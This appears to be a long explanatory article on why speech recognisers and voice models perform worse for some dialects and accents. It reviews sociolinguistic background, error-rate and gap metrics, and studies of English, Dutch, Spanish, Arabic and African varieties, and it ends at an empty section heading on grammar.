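# Dialect and accent performance gaps in speech models, and whose speech the models are built for

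## How speech varies and how speech models process it

Speech models are computer systems that turn speech into text, turn text into speech, or answer spoken questions. Phone assistants, automatic captions, medical dictation and some automatically scored job interviews depend on them. The models work better for some ways of speaking a language than for others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 400 studies, lists higher error rates for speakers of African American English and of regional dialects, and for people speaking a second language. These gaps are partly due to how speech varies and partly due to how engineers build and score the systems.

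### Accent, dialect and variety

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation, including vowels, consonants, stress, pitch and rhythm. For example, some Americans pronounce *dawn* and *Don* differently and others do not, and many Southerners stress the first syllable of *insurance*. Barrett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Things linguists know about language* that everyone who speaks has an accent, including newsreaders and English professors, because nobody can speak without sounds. People mostly notice an accent when it differs from the speech around them.

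A dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. Someone in Glasgow might ask a group of friends, "Are yous coming out the night?" *Yous* is a plural of *you*, and *the night* means tonight. If a Londoner read that sentence in a London accent, the grammar would still be Scottish. The Glaswegian could also say "Are you coming out tonight?" and keep the Glasgow accent. This matters for speech models because a dialect can show up in a written transcript, while an accent normally doesn't. "Variety" is the neutral word for any form of a language, prestigious or not.

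Varieties differ by region, ethnic community and whether the speaker learned the language first or later. African American English, for example, is a rule-governed variety that many, though not all, African Americans speak. Second-language accents arise because adults who learn a new language usually carry over the sound system of their first. Spanish does not distinguish the opening sounds of *sheep* and *cheap*, so a Spanish speaker may pronounce *chair* like *share*. An English speaker may likewise give *Pedro* an English vowel. Barrett and colleagues stress that such an accent has little to do with how well the person can use the language.

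Listeners often confuse native regional varieties with the speech of learners. Many people in India grow up speaking English, yet Americans tend to class their speech with that of learners. Lin and colleagues describe datasets that likewise label divergent regional varieties as "non-native". Testing a recogniser (a system that turns speech into text) on a mixture of native speakers and learners cannot show which speakers it transcribes poorly, and a good result for Texans is not much evidence about how well it handles Vietnamese learners of English.

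### Variation follows patterns

Little of this variation is random, as a survey from November 1962 shows. *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* (Labov, 1972) describes visits to three Manhattan stores: the expensive Saks Fifth Avenue, the mid-priced Macy's and the cheap S. Klein. New Yorkers at the time sometimes pronounced the r in words like *fourth* and *floor* and sometimes dropped it. Labov, a linguist, asked employees the way to a department on the fourth floor. When they answered "Fourth floor", he said "Excuse me?" and they usually repeated it more carefully. He then stepped out of sight and wrote down which r's they had pronounced. The survey covered 264 employees in about six and a half hours.

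At Saks, 62% of the staff Labov spoke to pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at Klein's. The staff did broadly similar jobs, and Labov thought Saks probably paid less than Macy's, so the order seems to reflect the stores' prestige rather than pay.

When people repeated the word *floor*, the share of clear cases with an r rose from 44% to 61% at Macy's, almost matching Saks, where it went from 63% to 64%. At Klein's it rose from 8% to 18%. Labov concluded that at least some speakers in all three shops, including many who did not normally use the r, regarded it as the proper form for careful speech.

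The data for each person are thin, at most four r's, and one listener judged them all by ear. Black employees made up 25% of the sample at Klein's and 3% at Saks, and those at Klein's used the r less than their white colleagues, so the gap between the shops partly reflects ethnicity. Labov counted this as part of the same social ranking, since employers gave Black workers the less desirable jobs. Researchers have followed up the broad result for an unusually long time. Guy, in *Saks vs. Macys*, compares it with repeat studies by Fowler in 1986 and Mather in 2009, and describes an r that "marches on" through the city's shops.

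Whether a speaker pronounces an r depends on who is speaking, how carefully they speak, and where in the word the r falls, so a speech model with enough examples could learn the pattern. Neither pronunciation is better in itself. Barrett and colleagues give the example of *h* at the start of a word, which a "good" French accent never sounds and a "good" British accent always does.

### The standard variety and the belief behind it

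The standard variety of a language is the one treated as correct in schools, broadcasting and written norms. For American English, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green prefers the name Mainstream US English, because "standard" invites "substandard" as its opposite. Lippi-Green (1997) argues in *The standard language myth* that a spoken standard can only be an abstraction. People describe it confidently, as they could a unicorn, but their descriptions conflict. Its speakers supposedly have no regional accent, yet come from the Midwest or the far West and never from the South.

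In a study Lippi-Green cites, Dennis Preston asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct the English there was. They ranked their own part of the country among the best and Mississippi last, and they agreed about Mississippi more than about anywhere else.

Linguists call the underlying belief standard language ideology. Lippi-Green defines it as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language" and names schools, the media and the courts among the institutions that promote it. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda, whom Lippi-Green quotes, observes that when two people speak differently, each differs equally from the other, but if one belongs to a dominant group, people hear that person's speech as normal and the other's as an accent.

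Lippi-Green's "myth" is about spoken English. Written English does have a standard, supported by dictionaries and style guides. Merriam-Webster's editors conceded in 1993 that educated speakers, their only measure of correct pronunciation, vary a good deal among themselves. It is therefore reasonable to describe a standard variety of speech as a cluster of similar and prestigious ways of speaking, as long as it isn't mistaken for a single accent or the absence of one.

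Speech recognisers produce writing, so somebody has to decide how to spell what a speaker said. That decision brings the written standard into the system even when the speaker did not use it. Lin and colleagues treat standard language ideology as a bias that exists before any engineering starts and enters speech technology through training recordings made mostly in prestigious varieties.

### One request, two kinds of system

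Suppose the Glaswegian picks up a phone and says, "Text my sisters, are yous coming out the night?"

In a cascaded system, three separate components handle the request in turn. First, the recogniser's encoder turns the sound into internal features, and its decoder turns those features into words. A language model then identifies the words as a request to send a message, calls the messaging app and generates a short confirmation. Finally, a synthesiser turns the confirmation into audio, in a voice the developer has picked.

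*TASTE2* (2026), a paper on conversational speech models, explains that emotion, rhythm and speaking rate cannot influence the language model in a cascade because only text passes between these components. The same is true of accent. The language model cannot distinguish a Glasgow voice from a Californian one unless the wording differs, and if the recogniser has written *you* for *yous*, part of the dialect is lost too. Errors also carry forward, because the language model cannot check a wrong word against the audio. Lin and colleagues add that the resulting failure may belong to no single component, which leaves the speaker with nobody to hold responsible.

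*WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) gives a rough idea of what is lost when a system transcribes speech before responding to it. The paper compared models that take in audio directly with a plain cascade of the recogniser Whisper, the language model Qwen2.5 and the synthesiser MeloTTS. The cascade did about as well overall as two of those models, GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM, and fell clearly behind only on questions that depended on stress or tone of voice.

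A speech language model takes in audio directly, without needing a transcript. In a common design, an encoder again turns the sound into features, but a small connecting network then converts them into a form the language model can process alongside text. The model that composes the answer therefore receives the accent along with the words, and could in principle use it to interpret *the night* as "tonight" or to judge the speaker.

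A speech language model may not use the speaker's accent, however. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four speech language models with cascades. For the three models with public weights, Billa built each cascade around the same language model that the speech model used, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the comparison. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Agreement on individual answers was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both systems were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found words from the transcript in the model's intermediate layers and showed that its answers depended on that internal text.

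Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, diverged a good deal more from its cascade, but diverging did not mean using the voice well. On a test of recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, all three public models scored below the strongest cascade, which used only the words.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports a similar result for speaking style, meaning tone and delivery. In the models it examined, the encoders captured style strongly, but the later stages often made no use of it. Neither paper tested accent, and Billa's four models date from 2024 and 2025, so this is indirect evidence about how current voice agents treat accent. It does show that a model with access to the sound may make no use of it.

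Commercial products do not divide neatly into the two kinds. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* offers developers three arrangements: a chained pipeline, a single voice model, and GPT-Live, which keeps up the conversation while a separate system does other work. The company's September 2026 announcement of GPT‑Live‑1 describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time and can delegate deeper reasoning to other models. The voice model then receives the speaker's accent, but the model that reasons about the request may not. Marketing terms are not much help in telling the kinds apart. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents a product from the voice company ElevenLabs as "speech to speech", but later explains that it has a cascaded architecture.

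### Measuring errors and gaps

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, a text that a person made from the same recording, and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. The rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose the recogniser turns the Glaswegian's question into "are you coming out tonight":

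| Reference | are | yous | coming | out | the | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | are | you | coming | out | (none) | tonight |
| Error | | substitution | | | deletion | substitution |

That makes two substitutions and one deletion in six words, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%. The sisters would still understand the message. The measure weights every word equally, so a harmless rewording can add several errors, while dropping a *not*, which reverses the sentence's meaning, adds only one. Because insertions count too, the rate can exceed 100%.

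To compare groups of speakers, researchers work out a rate for each group and then summarise the gap, and the choice of summary matters more than one might expect. Three are common:

- The absolute difference is one group's rate minus another's, in percentage points.
- The ratio of two groups is one group's rate divided by another's.
- The worst-to-best ratio is the highest rate among all the groups divided by the lowest.

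Take three imaginary groups of speakers and a recogniser that improves for all of them:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Difference, B − A | Ratio, B / A | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Newer version | 4% | 10% | 12% | 6 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The gap between A and B has narrowed when measured as a difference in error rates, but widened when measured as a ratio. Across all three groups, the ratio of the worst error rate to the best has not changed. All of these figures are correct. The difference is closer to what a user experiences because it gives the number of extra errors per hundred words. The ratio shows whether the system's builders have served one group better than another, relative to the accuracy they have shown they can achieve, but it becomes unstable when the lower error rate is close to zero.

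Adding another group to a test can raise the worst-to-best ratio but never lower it, so a study of twenty accents will tend to report a larger ratio than a study of three. Small groups with noisy estimates also push the ratio up. Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap is not a sign of fairness if the system works badly for everybody, which is a good reason to report the underlying rates alongside any gap.

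### What it means for a system to be aligned to a variety

Error rates measure only part of how a speech system handles a variety. A system is aligned to a variety when it works best on that variety, treats it as correct, and speaks it by default. A system usually does all three for the same variety, but not always. A recogniser might recognise a Glaswegian speaker's words accurately but always write them as *you* and *tonight*, so it works for Scottish speech while treating standard English as correct. A voice agent might transcribe the speaker's question word for word, including *yous*, but reply in a Californian accent.

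## How large the recognition gaps are and whether they are closing

### The first measurements

In 2017 the linguist Rachael Tatman compared YouTube's automatic captions with what people had actually said in "accent challenge" videos, an online fashion in which people say where they come from and read out a list of words. The speakers came from five parts of the English-speaking world. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, reprint the word error rates that Tatman found:

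| Speakers from | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| California | 38% | 30% |
| New England | 49% | 37% |
| Georgia (US) | 56% | 37% |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% |

The captions were best for Californians and worst for Scots, a gap of about 20 points when women and men are weighted equally. They were also worse for women than for men overall, 51% against 37%, but that result has not held up well. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, found almost no gender difference in Dutch, and they cite a second 2017 study, by Tatman and Kasten, that found none in English. The New Zealand row also looks odd, probably because of a few individual voices rather than anything about New Zealand.

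*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), published three years later, is the best-known measurement of an ethnic gap. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five did worse on the Black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35%, compared with 19% for the white speakers. That is a difference of 16 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.8. The researchers matched the recordings for age and gender but not for region. The white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap may be regional.

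Speech recognisers have improved a great deal overall. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best systems of 2005 had error rates of around 20 to 30%, while the current leader on standard tests has about 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. This progress raises the hope that larger models trained on more speech will close the dialect and accent gaps too, without anyone having to aim for it.

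### Sixteen recognisers from 2021 to 2025

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested that hope in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 recognisers, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech of October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual of November 2025, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. Seven sets compare Mainstream US English with second-language accents. In one, the Speech Accent Archive, every speaker reads the same paragraph. Four others come from ALLSTAR, a collection of Northwestern University students reading from *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights, or two lists of short sentences. The eighth set, OpenSLR83, covers regional accents of Britain and Ireland, with Southern British English as the standard.

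For each set, the researchers subtracted the standard accent's error rate from that of the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the 16 systems, this gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English compared with Southern British English, to 26 percentage points, for Vietnamese-accented readings of *The Little Prince*.

The rank correlation between systems' release dates and gap sizes shows whether newer systems had smaller gaps. It would be −1 if every new system had a smaller gap than the one before, and close to 0 if there were no trend. The correlation was significantly negative for only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and L2-Arctic (−0.60). In L2-Arctic, speakers of six other languages read English sentences aloud.

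Even those two are not clear successes. In L2-Arctic, the system that performed best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. On the British and Irish recordings, the gap fell for several years and then widened with each of the latest releases. With Omnilingual, the newest system, the gap was back at 9.2 points, the average for the whole period.

The trend is bumpy because a newer system is quite often worse than an older one. Metzger and colleagues measure this with what they call mean degradation. Take every pair of systems in which $m_i$ came out before $m_j$, and work out how much the error rate rose:

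$$\Delta_{ij} = \text{WER}(m_j) - \text{WER}(m_i), \qquad i < j$$

The mean degradation is the average increase in error rate across only the pairs in which the later system is worse. For example, if four successive systems have error rates of 20%, 10%, 15% and 12% for some accent, the later system is worse in two of the six pairs, where the rate rises from 10% to 15% and from 10% to 12%. The mean degradation is the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5 percentage points.

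| Recordings | Accent with most errors | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's mean degradation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.3 | 3.9 | yes |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | no |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.3 | no |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | yes |
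| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.3 | yes |
| ALLSTAR, short sentences 1 | Nkore | 12.2 | 2.3 | yes |
| ALLSTAR, short sentences 2 | Nkore | 14.4 | 2.6 | yes |

Setbacks were larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and significantly larger in six. The differences were widest for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers always testing new systems on US English but only sometimes on other accents, so setbacks on the others can go unnoticed.

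### How much weight the trend can bear

With only sixteen systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed a slow decline on the other six sets. "Scant", the word Metzger and colleagues use for the evidence of a shrinking gap, is a fair description, but the results do not rule out that the gaps have shrunk.

The gaps also describe the worst-served accent in each set, and a typical second-language accent would show a smaller one. This matters most for ALLSTAR, where the researchers had 23 varieties to choose from and only about five speakers per first language. Speakers differ a lot even within a variety, so in a group of five, one speaker who is hard to recognize can make the whole accent look hard. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech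 recognition*, tested thirteen men who spoke non-standard varieties of British English and found that accuracy varied among them, partly because of how fluently and precisely each man spoke. The weakest comparison is for unscripted speech in L2-Arctic, where the standard accent is represented by a single recording that one of the researchers made.

Mean degradation also tends to be higher for accents that already have high error rates, whatever developers do. If a new system makes twice as many errors for everybody, a group at 2% goes to 4% and a group at 20% goes to 40%. The first group's setback is 2 points and the second's is 20, although both error rates rose by the same proportion. A 20-point rise does make the product much worse for the people using it, but high mean degradation is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The measure also ignores improvements, so an accent could have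 a high score and still be recognized far better than in 2021.

The largest setback in the study is a rise of 65 points for Nkore speakers on one list of short sentences, between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, which came out a few months later. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and Zhang and colleagues say that its English is not very good as a result. MMS is hardly a new generation of Whisper, and people who were happy with Whisper did not have to switch.

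Some setbacks remain even after allowing for this objection. NVIDIA's Canary, from July 2025, has an error rate of about 5% on a leading public benchmark for recognisers. Yet it did 10.1 points worse than a 2022 Whisper model on Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*, and 6.7 points worse than the first Whisper on one of the lists of short sentences. When one speaker said "the salt shaker is empty", the old model transcribed it correctly, but Canary wrote "the sword sheikah is empty". A developer who chose a recogniser by its benchmark score in 2025 could have unknowingly picked a worse one for these speakers.

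The results show little about regional accents because seven of the eight sets concern people who learned English as a second language. African American English is not among the groups, so the study cannot show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues measured in 2020 has closed.

### One product, one year apart

Following one product over time avoids comparing systems with different purposes. Zhang and colleagues did this for Microsoft's commercial speech service, as part of a larger test of nine company systems on Dutch. The service has separate settings for the Dutch of the Netherlands and for Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. In June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers tested both settings on the same recordings of five groups: native children, teenagers and older adults, and children and adults learning Dutch. Each group read aloud and talked to a machine, in both the Netherlands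 and Flanders, which makes 20 combinations of group, task and region.

After a year of updates, the Dutch setting had become worse in 19 of the 20 cases, while the Flemish setting had hardly changed. Yet the Dutch setting's gap between adult learners and native teenagers was smaller in 2025 than in 2024 in three of the four kinds of recording. Measuring only this gap would have made the service seem to have improved, when it had become worse for nearly everybody.

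In the same tests, every system did significantly worse on learners of Dutch than on native speakers. The largest gap between these two groups in any system was 41.4 percentage points, while the largest gap between age groups was 16.1. Regional differences in the Netherlands were small among children and teenagers but larger among older adults, for whom the systems made the most errors on people from the southern edge of the country. Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already covers regional variation fairly well.

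That may be true of regional accents in Dutch, but the gap for learners is not due to accent alone. Most of the adult learners were at the two lowest levels of the European proficiency scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hesitations, speaking rate and sentence structure can differ between groups and affect the error rate. The models might recognize a fluent Dutch speaker with a Turkish accent much more accurately than these figures suggest.

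### Recognisers against human listeners

If people also find some speech hard to understand, part of a gap may come from the recordings and not from the recogniser. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) is a first comparison of human and machine recognition for Dutch. It tested native Dutch listeners and several recognisers on speech by Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. The best recogniser was Google Telephony, which Google designed for phone calls.

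In *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech compared to AI-based ASR*, Popa, a student at Delft University of Technology, had Dutch listeners type out 40 short recordings of Flemish speech, ten from each of four regions. They worked in a quiet room with a headset and could play each recording at most twice. The speech recognisers made fewer errors than the listeners. People misspelled words and made guesses that fitted the context, while the recognisers more often wrote something unrelated. Both had trouble with short everyday forms such as *'t* for *het* ("it" or "the").

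These results make it harder to argue that recognisers are uniquely bad at Flemish, or at the speech of children and older people. A listener from Amsterdam, for example, also misses words when a West Fleming speaks.

But a listener from Amsterdam is an outsider to West Flemish. West Flemings understand one another, so a neighbour or local doctor would be a more demanding standard for a system meant for Flemish people. The task was also hard for human listeners, because the sentences came without any surrounding conversation and listeners couldn't ask about a word they had missed, as they could in ordinary life. They could also lose marks for misspelling words they had understood.

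Huisman and colleagues did not test learners of Dutch, the group with the largest gap in the work of Zhang and colleagues, so parity on Flemish is not evidence of parity for learners. When they ran the recognisers on the full collection their recordings came from, they found that the choice of test items influenced the conclusions. They rightly call the comparison preliminary.

### Spanish and African varieties

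Most of these studies measure gaps against one obvious standard, but Spanish has several national standards. YouTube offers a single setting for Spanish captions regardless of country. Jimenez and Kern tested it on speakers from seven Latin American countries and territories. Error rates ranged from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinians. This gap of 8 points, or a ratio of 1.5, is much smaller than the gaps Tatman found for English on the same platform, though the recordings are too different for a direct comparison.

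The order is surprising because Caribbean speakers, Puerto Ricans included, often weaken or drop the *s* at the end of a syllable, and Jimenez and Kern describe their speech as rapid. Both traits would be expected to make recognition harder. The recordings may explain the order. Most of the speakers read from a script originally written for Mexican Spanish and then adapted, with some room to improvise. People tend to speak carefully when they read aloud, as Labov's shop staff did when he asked them to repeat themselves, so a Puerto Rican reading a script may well pronounce more of the *s*'s than she would in casual speech. The Puerto Rican recordings also come from New York, San Francisco and London, while the Mexican ones come from TEDx talks, which are a different kind of speech.

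The figures therefore show differences between accents in fairly formal Spanish. They show less about caption accuracy on dialect words and grammar, because native speakers of each variety adapted only a small part of the script.

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) compares speech language models with conventional recognisers on a much broader test, which covers more than 100 African accents of English, African-accented French and Arabic, and 20 African languages. Accuracy varied substantially even among the African languages that a model officially supports, so a product's list of languages is a poor guide to how well it will work. The systems were particularly weak on unscripted speech. Both findings are reasons for caution about the low error rates that developers report, which often come from read speech in well-resourced languages.

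### Commercial systems in the second half of 2026

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the voice company Hume AI, gives the most useful recent figures for English. It tested 40 commercial and open recognisers on clips from online videos in 23 accents. The gap between native and non-native speakers varied widely between products. Among the systems it highlights, ElevenLabs' Scribe made 2.15 more errors per hundred words for non-native speakers than for native speakers, while AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro made 8.04 more, which is enough to make dictation tiresome.

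Many systems had the most trouble with a group that Ayllon and colleagues call "second-language" English, which includes Indian, Nigerian and Filipino varieties. The label is awkward because many of these speakers grew up with English. The ten best systems had error rates between 6.58% and 12.96% on this group, and between 4.38% and 6.96% on what the researchers class as native English. They estimate that "second-language" speech is 1.5 to 2 times as hard for the systems as native speech.

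Koenecke and colleagues found error rates of 35% and 19% in 2020, a ratio of about 1.8. Error rates are now far lower, but the worse-served group still gets between 1.5 and 2 times as many errors. The two studies cover different people and recordings, so they do not establish a trend. Still, they are consistent with everybody's errors falling by roughly the same proportion, in which case the gap would have shrunk as a difference but not as a ratio.

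The test has limits. It includes only ten clips per accent, about an hour of speech in total, so results for broad accent groups are more reliable than results for any single accent would be. Google's Gemini model assigned the accent labels, and human reviewers checked and corrected them. Hume AI also sells voice technology, though another company's product won overall.

A still newer test shows that some gaps are still very large. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed recordings to eleven current systems, including products from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Zoom, in October and early November 2026. They tested Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in schools and news broadcasts, and everyday Saudi and Emirati Arabic. Error rates on Emirati Arabic ranged from 48.8% to 61.8% across the systems. Where providers offered the option, telling a system which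 regional dialect to expect made almost no difference. The English results are less revealing about accents, because most come from one speaker and the recordings of many speakers were used to test whispering and background noise.

Part of that error rate may come from spelling. Arabic dialects have no standard written form, so a recogniser can identify a word correctly but spell it differently from the reference transcript. The test used only 20 clips of each variety, and each variety came from a different collection, so recording conditions may also have affected the results. Mansoor and colleagues work for a dictation software company that is developing a recogniser, although it was not included in the test.

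With those allowances, switching products would not have solved the problem for a speaker of Emirati Arabic. On 14 of the 20 Emirati clips, all eleven systems had error rates above 30%. This did not happen on any Modern Standard Arabic clip.

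## Which sounds, words and grammar recognisers get wrong

Speakers from Newcastle, in the north-east of England, often pronounce *tray* rather like a Londoner's *tree*. Some also say *nowt* for "nothing" and *wor* for "our". A recogniser can get any of these wrong, and the word error rate counts all these mistakes the same way. To find out which dialect features contribute to a gap, researchers have to go through the errors and match them to those features.

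### Sounds

Recognisers often get vowels wrong because accents differ so much in their vowels, and a slightly different vowel often makes a different word. In the Southern Vowel Shift, several vowels of Southern American English have moved relative to one another. *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics*, a paper on software for measuring vowels, compares Southern speakers with Northern ones. The Southerners' tongues are higher for the vowel of *bet* than for the vowel of *bait*, which reverses the usual order. The vowels of *bit* and *beat* show signs of a similar but weaker change.

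This can lead a recogniser to mistake *feast* for *faced*. A Northerner says the vowel in *feast* with the tongue near the roof of the mouth. A speaker with the shift may start it lower, roughly where the Northerner starts the vowel in *faced*. The two words have the same consonants, so a recogniser trained mostly on Northerners' speech may output *faced* unless the surrounding words make *feast* more likely.

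Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much the Southern Vowel Shift contributes to recognition errors in Appalachian English. People from eastern Tennessee and a comparison group from central Pennsylvania read aloud "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another short text. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a transcription tool for linguists, and checked which vowels it got wrong. DARLA had a higher error rate on the Tennesseans' speech, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of those errors to the shift.

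But DARLA is a weak recogniser. In an earlier test, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) found word error rates of 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers from the Appalachian region. A tool this inaccurate for both groups would presumably have made some of the errors that fit the shift anyway. A current commercial system would also make better use of context. The 50.2% figure is therefore better evidence of which vowels are easy to confuse than of how a phone would transcribe speech today.

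Newcastle English causes similar problems with other vowels. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, and Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, used a collection of 72 hours of spontaneous speech from 160 local people. They chose the commercial recogniser Rev AI because it did better on these recordings than three rivals, but its word error rate was still about 32%. Two phoneticians compared its output with human transcripts while listening to the audio, and sorted the errors by likely cause. The 2025 study covered 1,076 errors from 32 speakers. The 2026 study extended this to 3,005 errors from 83 speakers:

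| Kind of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 1,826 | 60.8% | *like* → *lake* |
| Vocabulary and place names | 590 | 19.6% | *nowt* → *now* |
| Standard form for dialect form | 294 | 9.8% | *me life* → *my life* |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8% | *gan* ("go") → *gun* |
| Missing plural *-s* | 39 | 1.3% | *flats* → *flat* |
| Spelling | 21 | 0.7% | *favourite* → *favorite* |

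The researchers calculated these shares only from the Rev AI errors they could confidently link to the dialect, leaving out those due to noise or overlapping speech.

The vowel in *price* caused more errors than any other vowel. Newcastle speakers pronounce it in several ways, and the errors follow the pronunciation. Rev AI transcribed *like* as *lake*, *mind* as *mean* and *bikes* as *backs*. It also transcribed *say* as *see* 36 times. Another 414 errors involved *p*, *t* and *k*, which many Newcastle speakers pronounce with a catch in the throat. For example, it transcribed *bottom* as *bump* and *skipping* as *skiing*.

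Serditova and Tang measured 1,857 vowels from 12 speakers to check what they had heard. In southern standard English, the vowels of *face* and *goat* glide from one position to another. In Newcastle they are often steady, or glide towards the middle of the mouth. An older woman with one error on these vowels had clear standard glides, while a man with 15 errors and a woman with 12 had markedly local pronunciations. However, two women of the same age and background had much the same glides, but one had five errors and the other had one. The researchers picked the speakers for their error counts and discuss them case by case, so the measurements support the explanation but do not show how strong the effect is.

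Dropped consonants seem to affect recognition less. Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a word like *test*, saying *tes'*, which linguists call consonant cluster reduction. It is frequent in African American English but not unique to it. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, from interviews recorded between 1966 and 2019. A reduced cluster mainly affected whether the recogniser got that word right. Its effect on the word error rate of the whole utterance was small, and statistically significant for only one of the five systems.

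*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, counted how often a recogniser replaced a word with a "neighbour", a real word that sounds almost the same. Without a separate language model to guide its choice of words, the recogniser did so in only 1,006 of 12,734 wrong transcriptions (7.9%), so pairs like *feast* and *faced* represent only a small share of its errors.

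### Vowels and ethnicity in the Pacific Northwest

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for the sounds behind an ethnic gap among speakers from one region, Washington State. They recorded four African Americans, four white Americans, four ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and four members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Each speaker read a list of words in the frame "write ___ today". The researchers ran the recordings through the 2022 versions of Amazon's, Apple's, Google's and IBM's recognisers, and checked whether errors coincided with any of eleven pronunciation features.

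The average word error rate was 15% for the white speakers, 20% for the African Americans, 21% for the Yakama and 23% for the ChicanX speakers. For the African American speakers, Scott and colleagues emphasise two vowel features, which are keeping *cot* and *caught* distinct, as many Americans no longer do, and pronouncing *pin* and *pen* alike. The recognisers' errors included writing *cot* for *caught* and *pen* for *pin*.

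Across the four systems, the two features coincided with only 30 errors for the African American speakers and 14 for the white speakers. The African American speakers had 1,354 more errors than the white speakers in total, so the two features account for about 1% of the difference. Their true share might be larger, because the researchers marked only a few instances per speaker. The features also do not explain the other gaps. None of the Yakama speakers kept *cot* and *caught* distinct, yet they had more errors than the African American speakers.

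### Words and names

Vocabulary accounts for about a fifth of the Newcastle errors. A third of those, roughly 200, come from one word, *aye* ("yes"), which is nearly as many as all the grammar errors combined. A few speakers can greatly affect such totals: in the 2025 sample, two men used *aye* constantly and Rev AI got it wrong every time. Other frequent failures were *canny* ("good"), *bairn* ("child") and nearby place names such as Sunderland and Gateshead. Rev AI also made errors on *bloke*, *telly* and *loo*, which people use all over Britain, although the researchers had set it to UK English.

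Vocabulary may also explain some of the confusing results about gender. In the 2026 study, a statistical model predicted about nine vocabulary errors for a man and five for a woman, but there was no significant difference in pronunciation or grammar errors. Serditova and Tang suggest that men use more of the local forms. That difference would not show up in a test where people read from a script, because everyone would use the same words.

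Missing vocabulary cannot fully explain why recognisers get local names wrong, because a recogniser may transcribe the same name correctly at other times. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* examines transcripts by CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, of speech from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, some of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. The model got *Bradford* right 12 times out of 16 and *Leicester* 8 times out of 13. It sometimes transcribed *Bradford* as *Brazil* or *profile*, and it transcribed *Gurmukhi*, the script in which Sikh scripture is written, as *good monkey*.

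In the same study, 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning. About a quarter lost it but still made sense and sounded similar to what the man had said. For example, *I did look at that* became *I didn't look at that*, an error that someone checking the transcript could easily miss. The study had no comparison group with a standard accent, so it cannot show how many of the 1,341 errors were due to the men's accents.

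### Grammar

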